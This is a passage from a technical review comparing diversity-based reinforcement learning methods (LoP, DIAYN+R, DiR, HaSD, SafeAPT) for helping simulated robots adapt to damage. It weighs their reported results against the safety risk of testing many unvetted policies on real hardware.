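If LoP works by making policies rely on different inputs, its advantage should be clearest when Ant's sensors fail. With ten candidates, it averaged about 2,330 over the seven sensor tests, well above the single policy's 1,610 but slightly below the roughly 2,350 of Osa and colleagues' method. With five candidates, LoP was ahead of that method, at 2,460 to 2,240. Gaya and colleagues chose the failed inputs at random, so small differences may be due to chance. The tests support using LoP to cope with faulty sensors, but they don't show that differences in parameters work better than differences in actions.

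When gravity was 50% stronger, a large reward for different behaviour worked best. DIAYN+R with β = 1 scored 4,564 on Ant, compared with 1,711 for LoP and 380 for the single policy. But it scored only 5,388 in the training environment, where LoP scored 7,630. LoP trains all its policies for the highest return, so like SMERL it may miss solutions that perform poorly until the physics changes.

In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and the maximum return is 200. DIAYN+R led mostly because of the variant with a pole twice the usual length, where it scored 163 and LoP scored 56. With a very short pole, LoP scored 79 and DIAYN+R scored 51. Gaya and colleagues think CartPole suits DIAYN+R because a policy can keep the pole vertical while the cart drifts further left or right. Policies can therefore visit different states without losing any reward, so the main objection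 to rewarding different behaviour does not apply here.

### Telling five policies apart

To find out how differently the policies behave, Gaya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the states which of five policies was acting on HalfCheetah. They trained a separate classifier for each environment and each training run, using 100,000 steps of data, and tested it on new data. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

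| Method | Accuracy in the training environment | Accuracy in changed environments |
|---|---|---|
| LoP | 82% | 87% |
| DIAYN+R | 100% | 100% |

LoP's policies became easier to tell apart when the physics changed. Gaya and colleagues attribute this to the policies' different parameters, which make them react differently to states they had not encountered in training. So how policies differ in training may not show how they will differ after the physics changes.

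The rise of five percentage points is modest, and LoP's policies were already fairly easy to tell apart in training. DIAYN+R already scored 100%, so the test cannot show whether its policies also moved further apart. Despite this perfect score, its best policy usually did worse on the changed robot than LoP's best.

### Do different parameters mean different use of the inputs?

Gaya and colleagues conjectured that LoP's policies rely on different inputs, but did not measure this. Cheng and colleagues studied the question in ordinary policies for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained networks for three motions from different random seeds and compared how each network's first layer weights the positions and speeds of the joints. On a similarity scale where random networks score about 0.5 and identical ones score 1, networks trained for the same motion scored 0.92 to 0.94. For every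 motion, the weights averaged over 50 seeds were largest for the waist and hips, although the networks were not just reordered copies of one another. If a hip sensor failed, many of these networks might fail together despite their different parameters. LoP might avoid this because it trains its policies jointly and keeps the two ends of the line apart, but nobody has shown that it does.

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) point out that separately trained policies with similar returns can differ in behaviour, robustness and how they fail. They regard this variation as a defect because it makes debugging and safety checks unreliable. Their method keeps separate runs closer together by making actions more random during training wherever two estimates of future reward disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence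 between runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering performance. Someone building a population for adaptation would want to keep some of this variation.

Requiring every mixture to work may also limit LoP's variety. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that if no straight line of good networks joins two solutions, even after reordering their neurons, the solutions must work by different mechanisms. LoP cannot contain such a pair. For example, if no mixture of a trot and a three-legged hop worked, a single line could not include both, even though the robot might need the hop after losing a leg.

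### Other uses of a set of policies

Later work has used lines and other sets of policies for different purposes but has not repeated this comparison on damaged robots. *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) uses mixtures of parameters to learn tasks one after another. *Hierarchical Subspaces of Policies for Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does the same with recorded data, and checks whether the existing mixtures are good enough for a new task before adding more parameters.

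Some newer methods also replace the step of trying each policy and keeping the best. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) starts from one value of the latent variable and improves it in small steps while the agent practises a task. Performance dropped much less than when other methods adjusted the policy's actions directly. This could matter on a real robot, which may fall if performance drops suddenly.

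Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) use no trials in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They train several networks with different initial weights to imitate the same policy, then average their outputs. The average can do significantly better than the original policy in unseen environments. But they assume several training environments that resemble the test environments, and averaging won't produce a gait suited to a missing leg if every network has learned the old gait.

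An agent can also keep several policies and switch between them. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes HiP3, which chooses among five candidate policies based on the current state and keeps learning which one works best in which states. In 12 new task settings, it never used a single candidate for the whole run. In one example, it soon began choosing one candidate most of the time and performed about as well as that candidate or slightly better, so switching is not always much better than picking the best policy once.

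## Diversity in Regulation: the safety objection and a proposed remedy

A designer who uses Line of Policies doesn't choose how the policies will differ in behaviour. Xu and colleagues argue that such diverse policies could do severe damage on a real machine because nobody can predict what they will do. In their own method, Diversity in Regulation (DiR), the designer selects which parts of the robot's movement should vary.

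### The objection

The argument has four premises:

1. A diversity reward pays for any difference its measure can detect, useful or not.
2. The population therefore contains behaviour that nobody specified.
3. Few-shot adaptation runs every policy on the changed system, including the strange ones.
4. Behaviour that nobody has checked can damage the robot or its surroundings.

If all four hold, the search for a policy that still works is itself a hazard. Xu and colleagues give the example of a quadruped that has to cross different terrains. Its designer wants it to walk in several ways, but a diversity reward may also produce policies that make it roll along the ground.

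Good evidence supports the second premise. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution, describes a cell in Cully and colleagues' hexapod repertoire for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The researchers expected the cell to stay empty, but MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. On a physical robot, that gait could break a camera mounted on top.

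The evidence for the fourth premise is thinner, since Xu and colleagues cite no case of a diverse policy damaging a robot. But engineers who train on real robots take the risk seriously. Grillotti and colleagues, for example, treat falling as a skill that can damage the robot, and define by hand which states count as safe.

The third premise also applies to DiR. Xu and colleagues criticise methods that collect data on the target system during training, because an immature policy could cause damage there. But their own adaptation step runs on the target system for 200 episodes, although with fully trained policies.

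They also complain about waste. A policy that rolls on the ground takes up one of the ten places in the population, leaving fewer policies that might work after the dynamics change. One can test this by measuring returns, but testing the safety complaint would require counting falls, collisions or broken parts.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Nobody knows before training which behaviours the algorithm will find. The hexapod's elbow-walking gait was unpredictable in this sense, but once its designers had watched the video, they knew what the gait looked like and could have deleted it.

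A trained policy can also vary from one episode to the next. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, point out that training often encourages random actions for exploration, which makes a robot's movements hard for people nearby to anticipate. They measure unpredictability with the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about where the agent will go next. Their method subtracts the entropy rate from the reward, so the agent gives up some return to become more predictable.

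Finally, a policy that is perfectly regular on an undamaged robot may do something new when the dynamics change. LoP's policies, for example, became easier for a classifier to tell apart in changed environments. A robot with only one policy can have this problem too. Kumar and colleagues describe a robot that has learned to pick up a set of objects and may behave unpredictably when some are missing or new ones appear. A population makes the problem worse because the robot has to try many policies under the new conditions.

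Kumar and colleagues also warn about SMERL itself. They write that a reward may not match what the designer wants, so it can be difficult to predict what a policy will do when deployed. Because SMERL learns several ways to earn the same reward, its predictability depends on how well the reward describes the task. Training that pushes five policies to solve the task differently is more likely to find a loophole that a single policy would have missed. Kumar and colleagues add that the policies may be unreliable in the real world if the underlying learning algorithm is unstable.

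### Does a high return keep behaviour within bounds?

One reply to the objection is that SMERL and DOMiNO already require every policy to perform the task well. A robot that rolls on the ground or falls over will rarely earn 90% of the best return, so training would probably exclude such behaviour.

This works best when the reward includes whatever makes behaviour dangerous. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained policies to move around a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. They gave SMERL a reward for travelling far from the start while avoiding the hazards. SMERL's policies scored slightly better on this reward than policies from their own method, HaSD, but covered less of the room.

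In a second test, a controller combined the learned policies to reach random goals. It had no information about the hazards, so its safety depended on what the policies had learned. LSD, the baseline in the first row, rewards policies for covering long distances in different directions and ignores hazards. HaSD adds a reward learned from simulated human preferences.

| Method | Source of information about hazards | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
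|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL | The true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| HaSD | Preferences | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | Preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |

SMERL's cost was only about a fifth lower than LSD's, even though SMERL's reward penalised hazards. This may be partly because the controller picked a new policy at every step. A policy that avoids hazards when it runs for a whole episode can still enter one when the controller switches to it in an unfamiliar position.

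A reward that measures only progress gives less protection. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) reports that simulated hexapods trained with PPO, without any diversity reward, quite often flipped onto their backs and walked upside down. The PPO hexapods travelled a median of 1.5 metres, half as far as the MAP-Elites hexapods. A threshold based on the better gaits might have excluded the upside-down ones. But SMERL bases its threshold on the return of an ordinary policy trained on the same task, so if that policy walks upside down, the other policies are judged against an upside-down gait.

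### Can someone inspect the policies first?

Another reply is that the operator can watch every policy in simulation and delete the dangerous ones. This largely deals with the surprises that training produces, and it is practical for ten policies but much less so for a repertoire of 13,000.

But watching the policies under normal conditions is a poor guide to how they will respond to a fault. In the SMERL tests, the HalfCheetah policy that came second in training was the worst of the five at a force of 300. Someone who had watched all five without the force would have had no obvious reason to delete that policy.

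The operator could also simulate the faults. Kim ran 1,944 long simulations of damaged hexapods, covering 81 combinations of damage type, leg, friction and time of damage, and used them to predict which gaits would last. The predictions helped when the same types of damage affected the three legs that the simulations had not covered. However, this approach needs a simulator that models a broken robot accurately and a list of likely faults. A population was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

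So neither reply fully answers the objection. DiR takes another approach and tries to influence which differences arise during training.

### Inferring an action from its effect

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. An inverse dynamics model works backwards, estimating from the states before and after a step which action the policy took. For a policy π, Bayes' rule gives

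T(a|s, s′) = P(s′|s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ P(s′|s, â) · π(â|s)

where the sum runs over all possible actions â and becomes an integral if actions are continuous. An action is a likely explanation if the policy often takes it in state s and it tends to lead to s′.

If only one action can lead from s to s′, every policy that makes this transition must take that action, so the policies' inverse models agree on it no matter how differently the policies behave. Xu and colleagues therefore use a state filter, f, to hide chosen state variables from the models. Several actions may then explain the same visible change, and the most likely one depends on the policy.

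They illustrate this with a two-joint robot arm. Suppose an action specifies how many degrees each joint turns, and the shoulder moves from 10° to 15°. Under policy A the elbow bends by 20° at the same time, and under policy B it straightens by 20°. The action is (5, 20) for A and (5, −20) for B.

A model given both joint angles can infer the action from how they change, whichever policy is acting. If the filter hides the elbow, both policies produce the same visible change, from 10° to 15° at the shoulder. A's inverse model infers (5, 20) from this, and B's infers (5, −20). DiR rewards this disagreement, but not differences in how the shoulder moves, because the visible angles reveal the shoulder's part of the action under either policy.

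The variables the filter removes are therefore the ones allowed to vary. The paper is inconsistent about this. It describes the removed variables, such as a quadruped's roll angle, as belonging to body parts that need no variety, but in the next sentence it recommends removing information about the legs to obtain different gaits. The experiments follow the second reading.

Written as mutual information, DiR's aim is to maximise

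I(a; z | f(s), f(s′)) = H(a | f(s), f(s′)) − H(a | f(s), f(s′), z)

where z is the policy. This is how much knowing the policy helps to identify the action once the filtered states are known. If A and B are equally likely and the elbow is hidden, it is log 2, or 0.69. With both joints visible, it is zero.

The designer can choose how much the filter removes, from nothing to everything. If it removes nothing, the states almost determine the action, so there is hardly any diversity left to reward. Removing everything means that training pushes the policies to act differently at all times, without regulating how they differ.

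To check that hiding variables has the expected effect, Xu and colleagues trained four inverse models on data from a simulated two-legged walker. The first received the full state, the second lacked the speeds of the foot joints, the third also lacked those of the lower legs, and the fourth also lacked those of the thighs. The models' predictions became more spread out as more variables were hidden.

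### Training one policy at a time

DiR trains its policies in sequence:

1. Train the first policy with PPO on the task reward alone. At the same time, train an inverse model, T₁, to infer the policy's actions from the filtered states.
2. Train a second policy with an added reward for actions that T₁ finds unlikely, and train its own inverse model, T₂.
3. Train each further policy in the same way, comparing its actions with the inverse models of all earlier policies.

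The reward for policy k at each step is

r_DiR = r + α/(k − 1) · Σ −log Tᵢ(a | f(s), f(s′))

where r is the task reward and the sum runs over the earlier policies, i = 1 to k − 1. The added reward is small if the earlier models would have expected the action and large if they would not. The weight α ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05, depending on the robot.

Training the policies in sequence has two advantages. The designer doesn't have to choose the number of policies beforehand and can keep adding policies until a useful gait appears. The earlier inverse models also stay fixed while a new policy learns, so the reward for a given action doesn't change during training as it does in SMERL, where the discriminator keeps changing.

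Because the reward averages over the earlier policies, it can be high for a new policy that is very similar to one of them. Suppose the third policy could either earn an average of 0.5 against T₁ and 5.5 against T₂, or earn 2.9 against both. The first option has the higher mean, 3.0, so DiR gives it the higher reward, although it may be nearly a copy of policy 1. The constrained problem from which Xu and colleagues derive the reward requires a minimum difference from every earlier policy, which would rule this out.

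Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed a measure of diversity to avoid this kind of problem. Their method, Diversity via Determinants (DvD), describes each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of states, then puts the similarity of every pair of policies, from 0 to 1, into a matrix. The population's diversity is this matrix's determinant, which is zero if any two policies are identical.

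For example, if two of three policies are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, their average pairwise similarity is 0.33 but the determinant is 0. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the average and the determinant are both 0.5. A method based on average similarity would therefore rate the population with the duplicate as more diverse. DvD trains all the policies together and adjusts the weight on diversity according to whether the reward has been improving.

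### An extra reward for noise

DiR's reward doesn't exactly measure the difference between two policies. The original problem uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions that the two inverse models infer. Write p for the distribution under the new policy and q for the distribution under an earlier one:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log p − Σ p log q = −H(p) + E[−log q]

The last term is the average added reward if the earlier inverse model is accurate. Rearranging gives

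E[−log q] = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

A policy can therefore earn more reward by being different or by acting more randomly. Xu and colleagues leave out the −H(p) term because it would push the policy towards less random actions, which they consider harmful for exploration. The main text and appendix of their paper are inconsistent about whether the resulting reward is an upper or lower bound on the divergence. By this formula, the reward is larger than the divergence whenever H(p) is positive.

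The effect can be large. Suppose an earlier policy's actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compare four possible new policies:

| Mean of new policy | Standard deviation | KL divergence | Entropy | Average added reward (before weighting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.81 | 2.11 | 2.92 |
| 1.73 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 2.92 |
| 1.73 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 2.54 |

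The second policy aims at the same action as the earlier one but is twice as noisy. It earns as much as the third, which aims at a clearly different action. The fourth has the largest divergence but earns less than the second or third because its actions are more precise.

More noise makes a policy less predictable from one episode to the next and can also damage the hardware. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, warn that drawing fresh noise at every step makes real robots move jerkily and can damage them. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, mention vibration and wear on the motors. When they drove a simulated arm with noise alone, independent noise at each step made its commands 19 times as jerky as slowly changing noise did.

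An operator can avoid most of this by switching off the noise after training and using the policy's mean action. The entropy in the formula measures uncertainty about the action given the filtered states, so even a deterministic policy can raise it by responding to the hidden variables.

### What the filter leaves possible

The filter is meant to stop rewarding certain differences. It does not forbid any behaviour, so the task reward has to discourage bad behaviour. Grillotti and colleagues' safety constraint, by contrast, penalises a policy for entering unsafe states.

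DiR also has no hard limit on how much return a policy may lose. SMERL maximises diversity while trying to keep return above a threshold. DiR starts from the reverse problem, maximising return while keeping diversity above a threshold, and then replaces the threshold with a fixed weight on diversity. If that weight is too high, a policy can score better by doing the task badly in an unusual way. One Hopper policy that Xu and colleagues illustrate hops on the spot, although the task is to move forwards.

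States that the earlier policies never reached pose a further problem. DiR's derivation assumes that each inverse model is nearly correct, but a model trained only on walking has no data on a robot rolling on its side. It may infer the wrong actions there even when it is given the roll angle, and DiR rewards the new policy for every action that the earlier models get wrong. The reward could then favour rolling, which the filter was supposed to discourage. Xu and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

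Choosing the filter also takes some knowledge of what might go wrong. Grillotti and colleagues say that the best variables for URSA's descriptor network are similarly hard to predict. For Walker, a two-legged robot, Xu and colleagues set up DiR to vary the right leg's movement by hiding the positions and speeds of that leg's joints and leaving those of the left leg visible. Both kinds of damage in their Walker tests affected the right leg, and they did not test a break in the left one.

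### Ten policies on damaged robots

The tests used four simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, and the four-legged Ant and Minitaur. DiR trained ten policies for each robot, and Xu and colleagues repeated the training with eight random seeds. After a change in dynamics, they ran each policy for 20 episodes and reported the best policy's return. The baselines included ten policies trained independently with PPO, and populations of ten trained with SMERL and DvD.

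| Damage | Independent training | DvD | SMERL | DiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, broken foot | 1,006 ± 1 | 1,016 ± 16 | 1,010 ± 7 | 1,342 ± 410 |
| Walker, broken leg | 2,868 ± 315 | 2,678 ± 268 | 2,308 ± 221 | 3,060 ± 199 |
| Ant, broken ankle | 1,119 ± 198 | 1,095 ± 208 | 1,177 ± 220 | 1,364 ± 312 |
| Ant, broken hip | 2,222 ± 460 | 1,998 ± 422 | 2,148 ± 642 | 2,534 ± 276 |
| Minitaur, motor failure | 2.6 ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.7 ± 1.7 | 3.1 ± 1.2 |

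DiR has the highest average in every row. Its clearest success is Walker with a broken foot, where the other methods all scored about 1,010. The standard version of this task gives one point for each step the robot stays upright, up to 1,000 steps, so a score near 1,000 suggests the robot was standing almost still. DiR's higher average and much larger spread probably mean some of its eight populations contained a gait that still worked, but others did not.

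The results vary a lot between training runs. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations over the eight seeds, none of the four differences between DiR and independent training on Walker and Ant would be significant at the 5% level in a t-test, although the difference for the broken foot comes close. All four differences favour DiR, which is some evidence of a real but modest benefit.

DiR showed no benefit on Hopper. With a broken foot, DvD, SMERL and DiR all scored between 999 and 1,000. With a broken leg, DvD scored 2,799, DiR 2,588 and SMERL 2,194, with spreads of more than 600. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because a one-legged robot has few alternative ways to move.

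Xu and colleagues also scaled the mass and friction of the robots' legs, ankles or feet. DiR did better than the other methods on Walker and Ant and about as well on Hopper. But it also did better at a scale of 1, which means no change, so some of its lead may come from better training. They suggest that its steadier reward helped.

DiR's results were mixed when sensors failed. When the position sensors on one of Ant's legs read zero, DiR had the highest average return for legs 1, 3 and 4. For leg 2 it came last, with 1,295 compared with 1,675 for DvD. Xu and colleagues think its policies may have relied on that leg's sensors. The method doesn't prevent this, because the filter removes variables only from the inverse models' inputs. The policies still receive the full state, so all ten can come to depend on the same sensor. On Walker, DiR was slightly ahead of independent training when the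 left leg's sensors failed and slightly behind when the right leg's did.

### How fair was the comparison?

The comparison may understate how well the rival methods can perform. Xu and colleagues found that computing the determinant for ten policies at once required too much computation, so they replaced it in DvD with a simpler reward for each policy. As printed, that reward is higher when two policies take similar actions, so their version of DvD discouraged diversity if the code matches the formula. Even if the formula is a misprint, the test used a simplified DvD.

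SMERL used the threshold and weight from its original paper, although the learning algorithm and most of the tasks were different. Gaya and colleagues noted that the threshold doesn't suit PPO well.

The diversity scores fit these doubts. Xu and colleagues scored the populations with DvD's determinant-based measure, using actions in 2,000 states:

| Robot | Independent training | DvD | SMERL | DiR |
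|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 71.6 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Hopper | 57.8 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 66.1 |
| Walker | 76.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| Minitaur | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 |

DiR scores significantly higher than all the other methods, though the margins are small. Except for SMERL on Hopper, DvD and SMERL hardly differ from independent training, which does not reward diversity. Independent training is therefore the more informative baseline for DiR.

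The experiments also use only one filter for each robot. Comparing it with a filter that removes everything, or one that hides the trunk instead of the legs, would have shown how much control the designer has.

### Did the policies become more predictable?

The gaits of the undamaged robots bear on the safety objection more directly than the returns after damage. Xu and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes and plotted how much of the time its feet touched the ground. On both Walker and Ant, DiR's policies were easier to tell apart by gait than the other methods' policies and more consistent from one episode to the next, so the extra reward for noise did not make these gaits erratic. On Walker, the gaits included hopping on both feet and hopping on one.

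The worst policies in the population also matter, because the robot has to try them. DiR's worst policies had higher returns than those of the other methods on Walker and Ant, and its results were competitive on Hopper and Minitaur. Xu and colleagues believe that regulating diversity prevents training from finding poor gaits. However, return is only a rough guide to danger, because a robot that stands still gets a low return without breaking anything, and a robot that runs fast can get a high return and still hit a wall.

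Neither result shows how the policies respond to damage. Xu and colleagues list the returns of all ten policies in one Hopper population with a broken leg. The returns range from 192 to 3,130, and six are below 500. In the standard version of the task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so these low returns probably mean early falls. At 20 episodes per policy, those six account for 120 episodes, so the search for the best policy on a physical robot might involve more than a hundred falls.

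Testing each policy once before deciding which to repeat would avoid many of these falls, but DiR provides no way to predict which policies will make the robot fall. Xu and colleagues did not test a physical robot or count falls, collisions or excessive forces. Their experiments support the complaint about waste, since DiR's populations usually contained a better policy for the damaged robot, but provide little evidence that searching for that policy is safer.

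### Regulating variety without a filter

HaSD lets a person judge behaviour directly instead of choosing variables. During training, the person sees two short stretches of movement and says which is preferable. A network learns a reward that explains these choices, and the policies maximise

r_HaSD = α · r_preference + r_diversity

with a larger α giving more weight to the person's judgement and less to variety. This can discourage movements that nobody thought of beforehand, such as carrying a glass of water on the robot's back, provided the person sees them.

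HaSD's results depend on how many comparisons the person makes. With 40 comparisons, its policies fitted the preferences about as poorly as those of LSD, which received none. Hussonnois and colleagues also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour, and the results were similar to those with simulated preferences. They did not test HaSD after a change in dynamics, and the method does not assume a task reward.

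Rietz and Stork (2023), in *Diversity for Contingency*, instead remove the diversity reward altogether. Their first policy learns the task as usual. When the second policy learns the same task, it may take only actions that are unlikely under the first:

π₁(a|s) ≤ ε₁

From the third policy on, each new policy must satisfy the same condition for every earlier one. To choose an action, the program samples from the new policy and rejects any action that breaks the condition. The policy is still trained to maximise the task reward, with the usual bonus for randomness, so it isn't rewarded for differing from earlier policies more than the condition requires.

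But the rule applies in every state, and in some states only one action is safe. When a walking robot starts to tip over, there may be only one good place to put its foot. If the first policy has learned to step there, the rule forbids the second from doing the same, so the second falls. DiR would reduce the second policy's reward for the safe step but still allow it.

Rietz and Stork also change how the robot uses its policies. It follows the best one until it detects a problem from its state, such as an obstacle blocking its path. It then goes back a few steps, runs an alternative policy for a while and returns to the best one, backing up further if it is still stuck. The robot therefore tries unfamiliar behaviour only when it needs to. They demonstrated this in a simple navigation task, with the numbers of steps chosen by hand, and compared it only with random actions. The method also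 depends on being able to go back, which is easy for a simulated vehicle in front of a blocked path but usually impossible for a robot that has fallen over.

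## SafeAPT: testing varied policies on a robot within a safety limit

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) restricts which policies the robot tries, whereas DiR is meant to influence which policies end up in the population. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki gave a robot a repertoire of policies, a numerical safety limit and a model that predicts whether each policy will stay within the limit. They also counted violations during the search.

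### A crawling humanoid with a force limit

SafeAPT builds on an earlier attempt to make the hexapod's search safer. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, warned that the original search often tries movements too extreme for the hardware, a serious problem for a fragile humanoid like the iCub, which cost about 250,000 euros. They simulated a damaged iCub that had to crawl as fast as possible without exceeding a limit on the total force at its points of contact.

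Their repertoire held about 1,500 gaits from a simulation of the undamaged robot. The descriptor recorded the share of time each arm and leg spent on the ground, plus the contact force. After the damage, one Gaussian process predicted each gait's speed and another its force. The robot then tried the gait with the highest value of

EI(x) · P(gait x is safe)

EI is the expected improvement, the average amount by which gait x should beat the best gait so far, with a slower result counting as zero.

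In a typical run of 30 trials, the original search made about 29 unsafe ones. It had no information about force, so this mainly shows that fast crawling nearly always broke the limit. The safety-aware search made fewer than 10 unsafe trials under three kinds of damage, and 14 under the fourth, a locked shoulder with the elbow stuck at an angle. It also found faster safe gaits, although the difference was not statistically significant for the fourth.

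Even so, 14 unsafe trials could wreck an expensive robot. The formula allows them because a large expected improvement can outweigh a considerable risk. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, call this approach constrained Bayesian optimisation. It requires only the final choice to respect the limit, whereas safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to do so. Safe methods usually start from settings known to be safe, but Papaspyros and colleagues thought these would be hard to identify after unknown damage.

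Kaushik and colleagues point out two further limitations. The repertoire serves a single goal, such as crawling forwards, and building one for a new goal typically takes several hours. Each extra safety constraint also adds a dimension to the descriptor, which makes the search less efficient.

### Keeping the safest policy for each goal

SafeAPT builds its repertoire in a simulator as follows.

1. Choose a range of dynamics that the real system might have, such as a range of friction, and draw several examples from it.
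2. Run each candidate policy under all of them. Record its average outcome, for example where a hockey puck stops, and its lowest safety score.
3. Use MAP-Elites to fill a grid of outcomes. If two policies fall in the same cell, keep the one with the higher lowest score.

Suppose the safety score is the puck's smallest distance from the table's edge, and two shots send the puck to the same place on average. Under three levels of friction, shot A scores 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05 metres, and shot B scores 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15. A has the higher average score, but SafeAPT keeps B because B's worst score is 0.15 metres, compared with 0.05 for A.

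SafeAPT uses no reward until the robot receives a goal. The robot then uses the stored simulations to estimate how close each policy will come to that goal, so one repertoire can be used for many goals and safety limits.

The hexapod's gaits all did the same task, whereas SafeAPT stores one policy for each outcome, and the robot can adapt by choosing a policy stored for a different outcome. If the real table has more friction than the simulated ones, a shot that overshot the target in simulation may stop on it. But if the only stored policy that reaches a place is unsafe, the robot has no alternative. The damaged robot arm in Cully and colleagues' work had the same limitation.

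Searching over outcomes also reduces the number of dimensions to search. One of SafeAPT's test policies had 204 parameters, but its outcome was a position described by two numbers. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), safe optimization methods may struggle to find new safe settings when there are more than ten parameters.

### Which policies the robot may try

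On the robot, SafeAPT uses one Gaussian process for reward and another for safety. Both start from the simulated values and correct them after each trial, as in the hexapod's search. For safety, the starting value is the lowest simulated score. The robot next tries the policy with the highest expected safe improvement:

ESI(x) = EI(x) · 1[μ(x) − κσ(x) ≥ λ]

Here μ(x) is the predicted safety score, σ(x) is its uncertainty and λ is the safety limit. The difference μ(x) − κσ(x) is a cautious estimate of the score, called a lower confidence bound, and a larger κ makes it more cautious. The term in square brackets equals 1 if this estimate reaches the limit and 0 if it doesn't.

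Suppose the puck has to stay at least 0.10 metres from the edge, and κ is 2:

| Shot | Expected improvement | Predicted distance (m) | Uncertainty (m) | Cautious estimate (m) | Score under the 2016 rule | Score under SafeAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |

The 2016 rule picks A despite a 16% chance of breaking the limit, while SafeAPT picks B. SafeAPT excludes C, which has the greatest predicted distance, because that prediction is too uncertain. Trying a similar shot could reduce the uncertainty and make C available.

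A simulated asteroid lander, for example, had to hover at 100 metres without ever dropping below 40. The model's safety predictions for lower flights were very uncertain, so the lander hovered at about 200 metres on its first trial. It then flew gradually lower in later trials until it reached 100.

If every policy fails the test, ESI is zero everywhere, so it cannot guide the choice. The published algorithm has no step for stopping or calling a person in that case.

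### The chance of a violation

If the Gaussian process is right, the true safety score follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The limit lies at least κ standard deviations below the mean for any policy that passes the test, so

P(violation) ≤ Φ(−κ)

where Φ(−κ) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than κ standard deviations below its mean. The risk is equal to this bound only if the cautious estimate lies exactly on the limit. Otherwise it is lower.

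| κ | Highest chance of violation per trial | Chance of at least one in 20 independent trials at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 97% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.7% |

A small risk in each trial can therefore become a large risk over a whole search. To keep the chance of any violation in 20 trials to 1%, the operator would need a κ of about 3.3. The trials are unlikely to be independent, since one error in the model can affect many similar policies. If they are not, the chance of at least one violation at κ = 2 could be as high as 20 × 2.3%, or about 46%.

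SafeAPT's constraint also applies to a policy's average safety score. If the score varies between episodes, a policy whose average is just above the limit can still fall below it in many episodes. Kaushik and colleagues don't state which κ they used, so readers can't compare their results with the bound.

The Gaussian process may also be wrong, which is a more basic problem. Stenger and colleagues found that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the theoretical guarantees. In one project they cite, poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process led to safety violations.

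Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe discuss this problem in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), which examines SafeOpt, a widely used method that also relies on a lower confidence bound. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), they and a colleague ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function, starting from safe settings. With a multiplier of 2, 2,862 runs tried something unsafe. With a mathematically valid multiplier, no run did, but computing that multiplier requires a number that roughly describes how large and irregular the unknown function is. When they set this number too low, 1,338 runs broke the limit.

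These percentages don't apply to SafeAPT, because it starts from simulated scores and Kaushik and colleagues tuned its settings on transfers between simulations. But the experiment shows that κ = 2 does not guarantee a 2.3% risk. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that engineers can't reliably derive the required number from what they normally know about a system, so nobody can currently ensure that methods like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

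Their alternative, LoSBO, assumes a known limit L on how fast the safety score can change between similar settings, and a known limit E on measurement error. After measuring a score y, it allows a setting at distance d if

y − E − L · d ≥ λ

For example, let y be 0.30 metres, E 0.02, L 1.5 and λ 0.10. A setting at a distance of 0.1 passes because its score must be at least 0.13, but one at 0.2 fails because its score could be as low as −0.02.

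This rule may be hard to apply to a repertoire. MAP-Elites can put two very different policies in neighbouring cells, so safety may change abruptly between them. L would then have to be so large that the robot could hardly try anything new.

### Violations in simulation and on a real arm

Kaushik and colleagues ran three simulated tests, each with an unknown physical property:

- The asteroid lander didn't know the strength of gravity.
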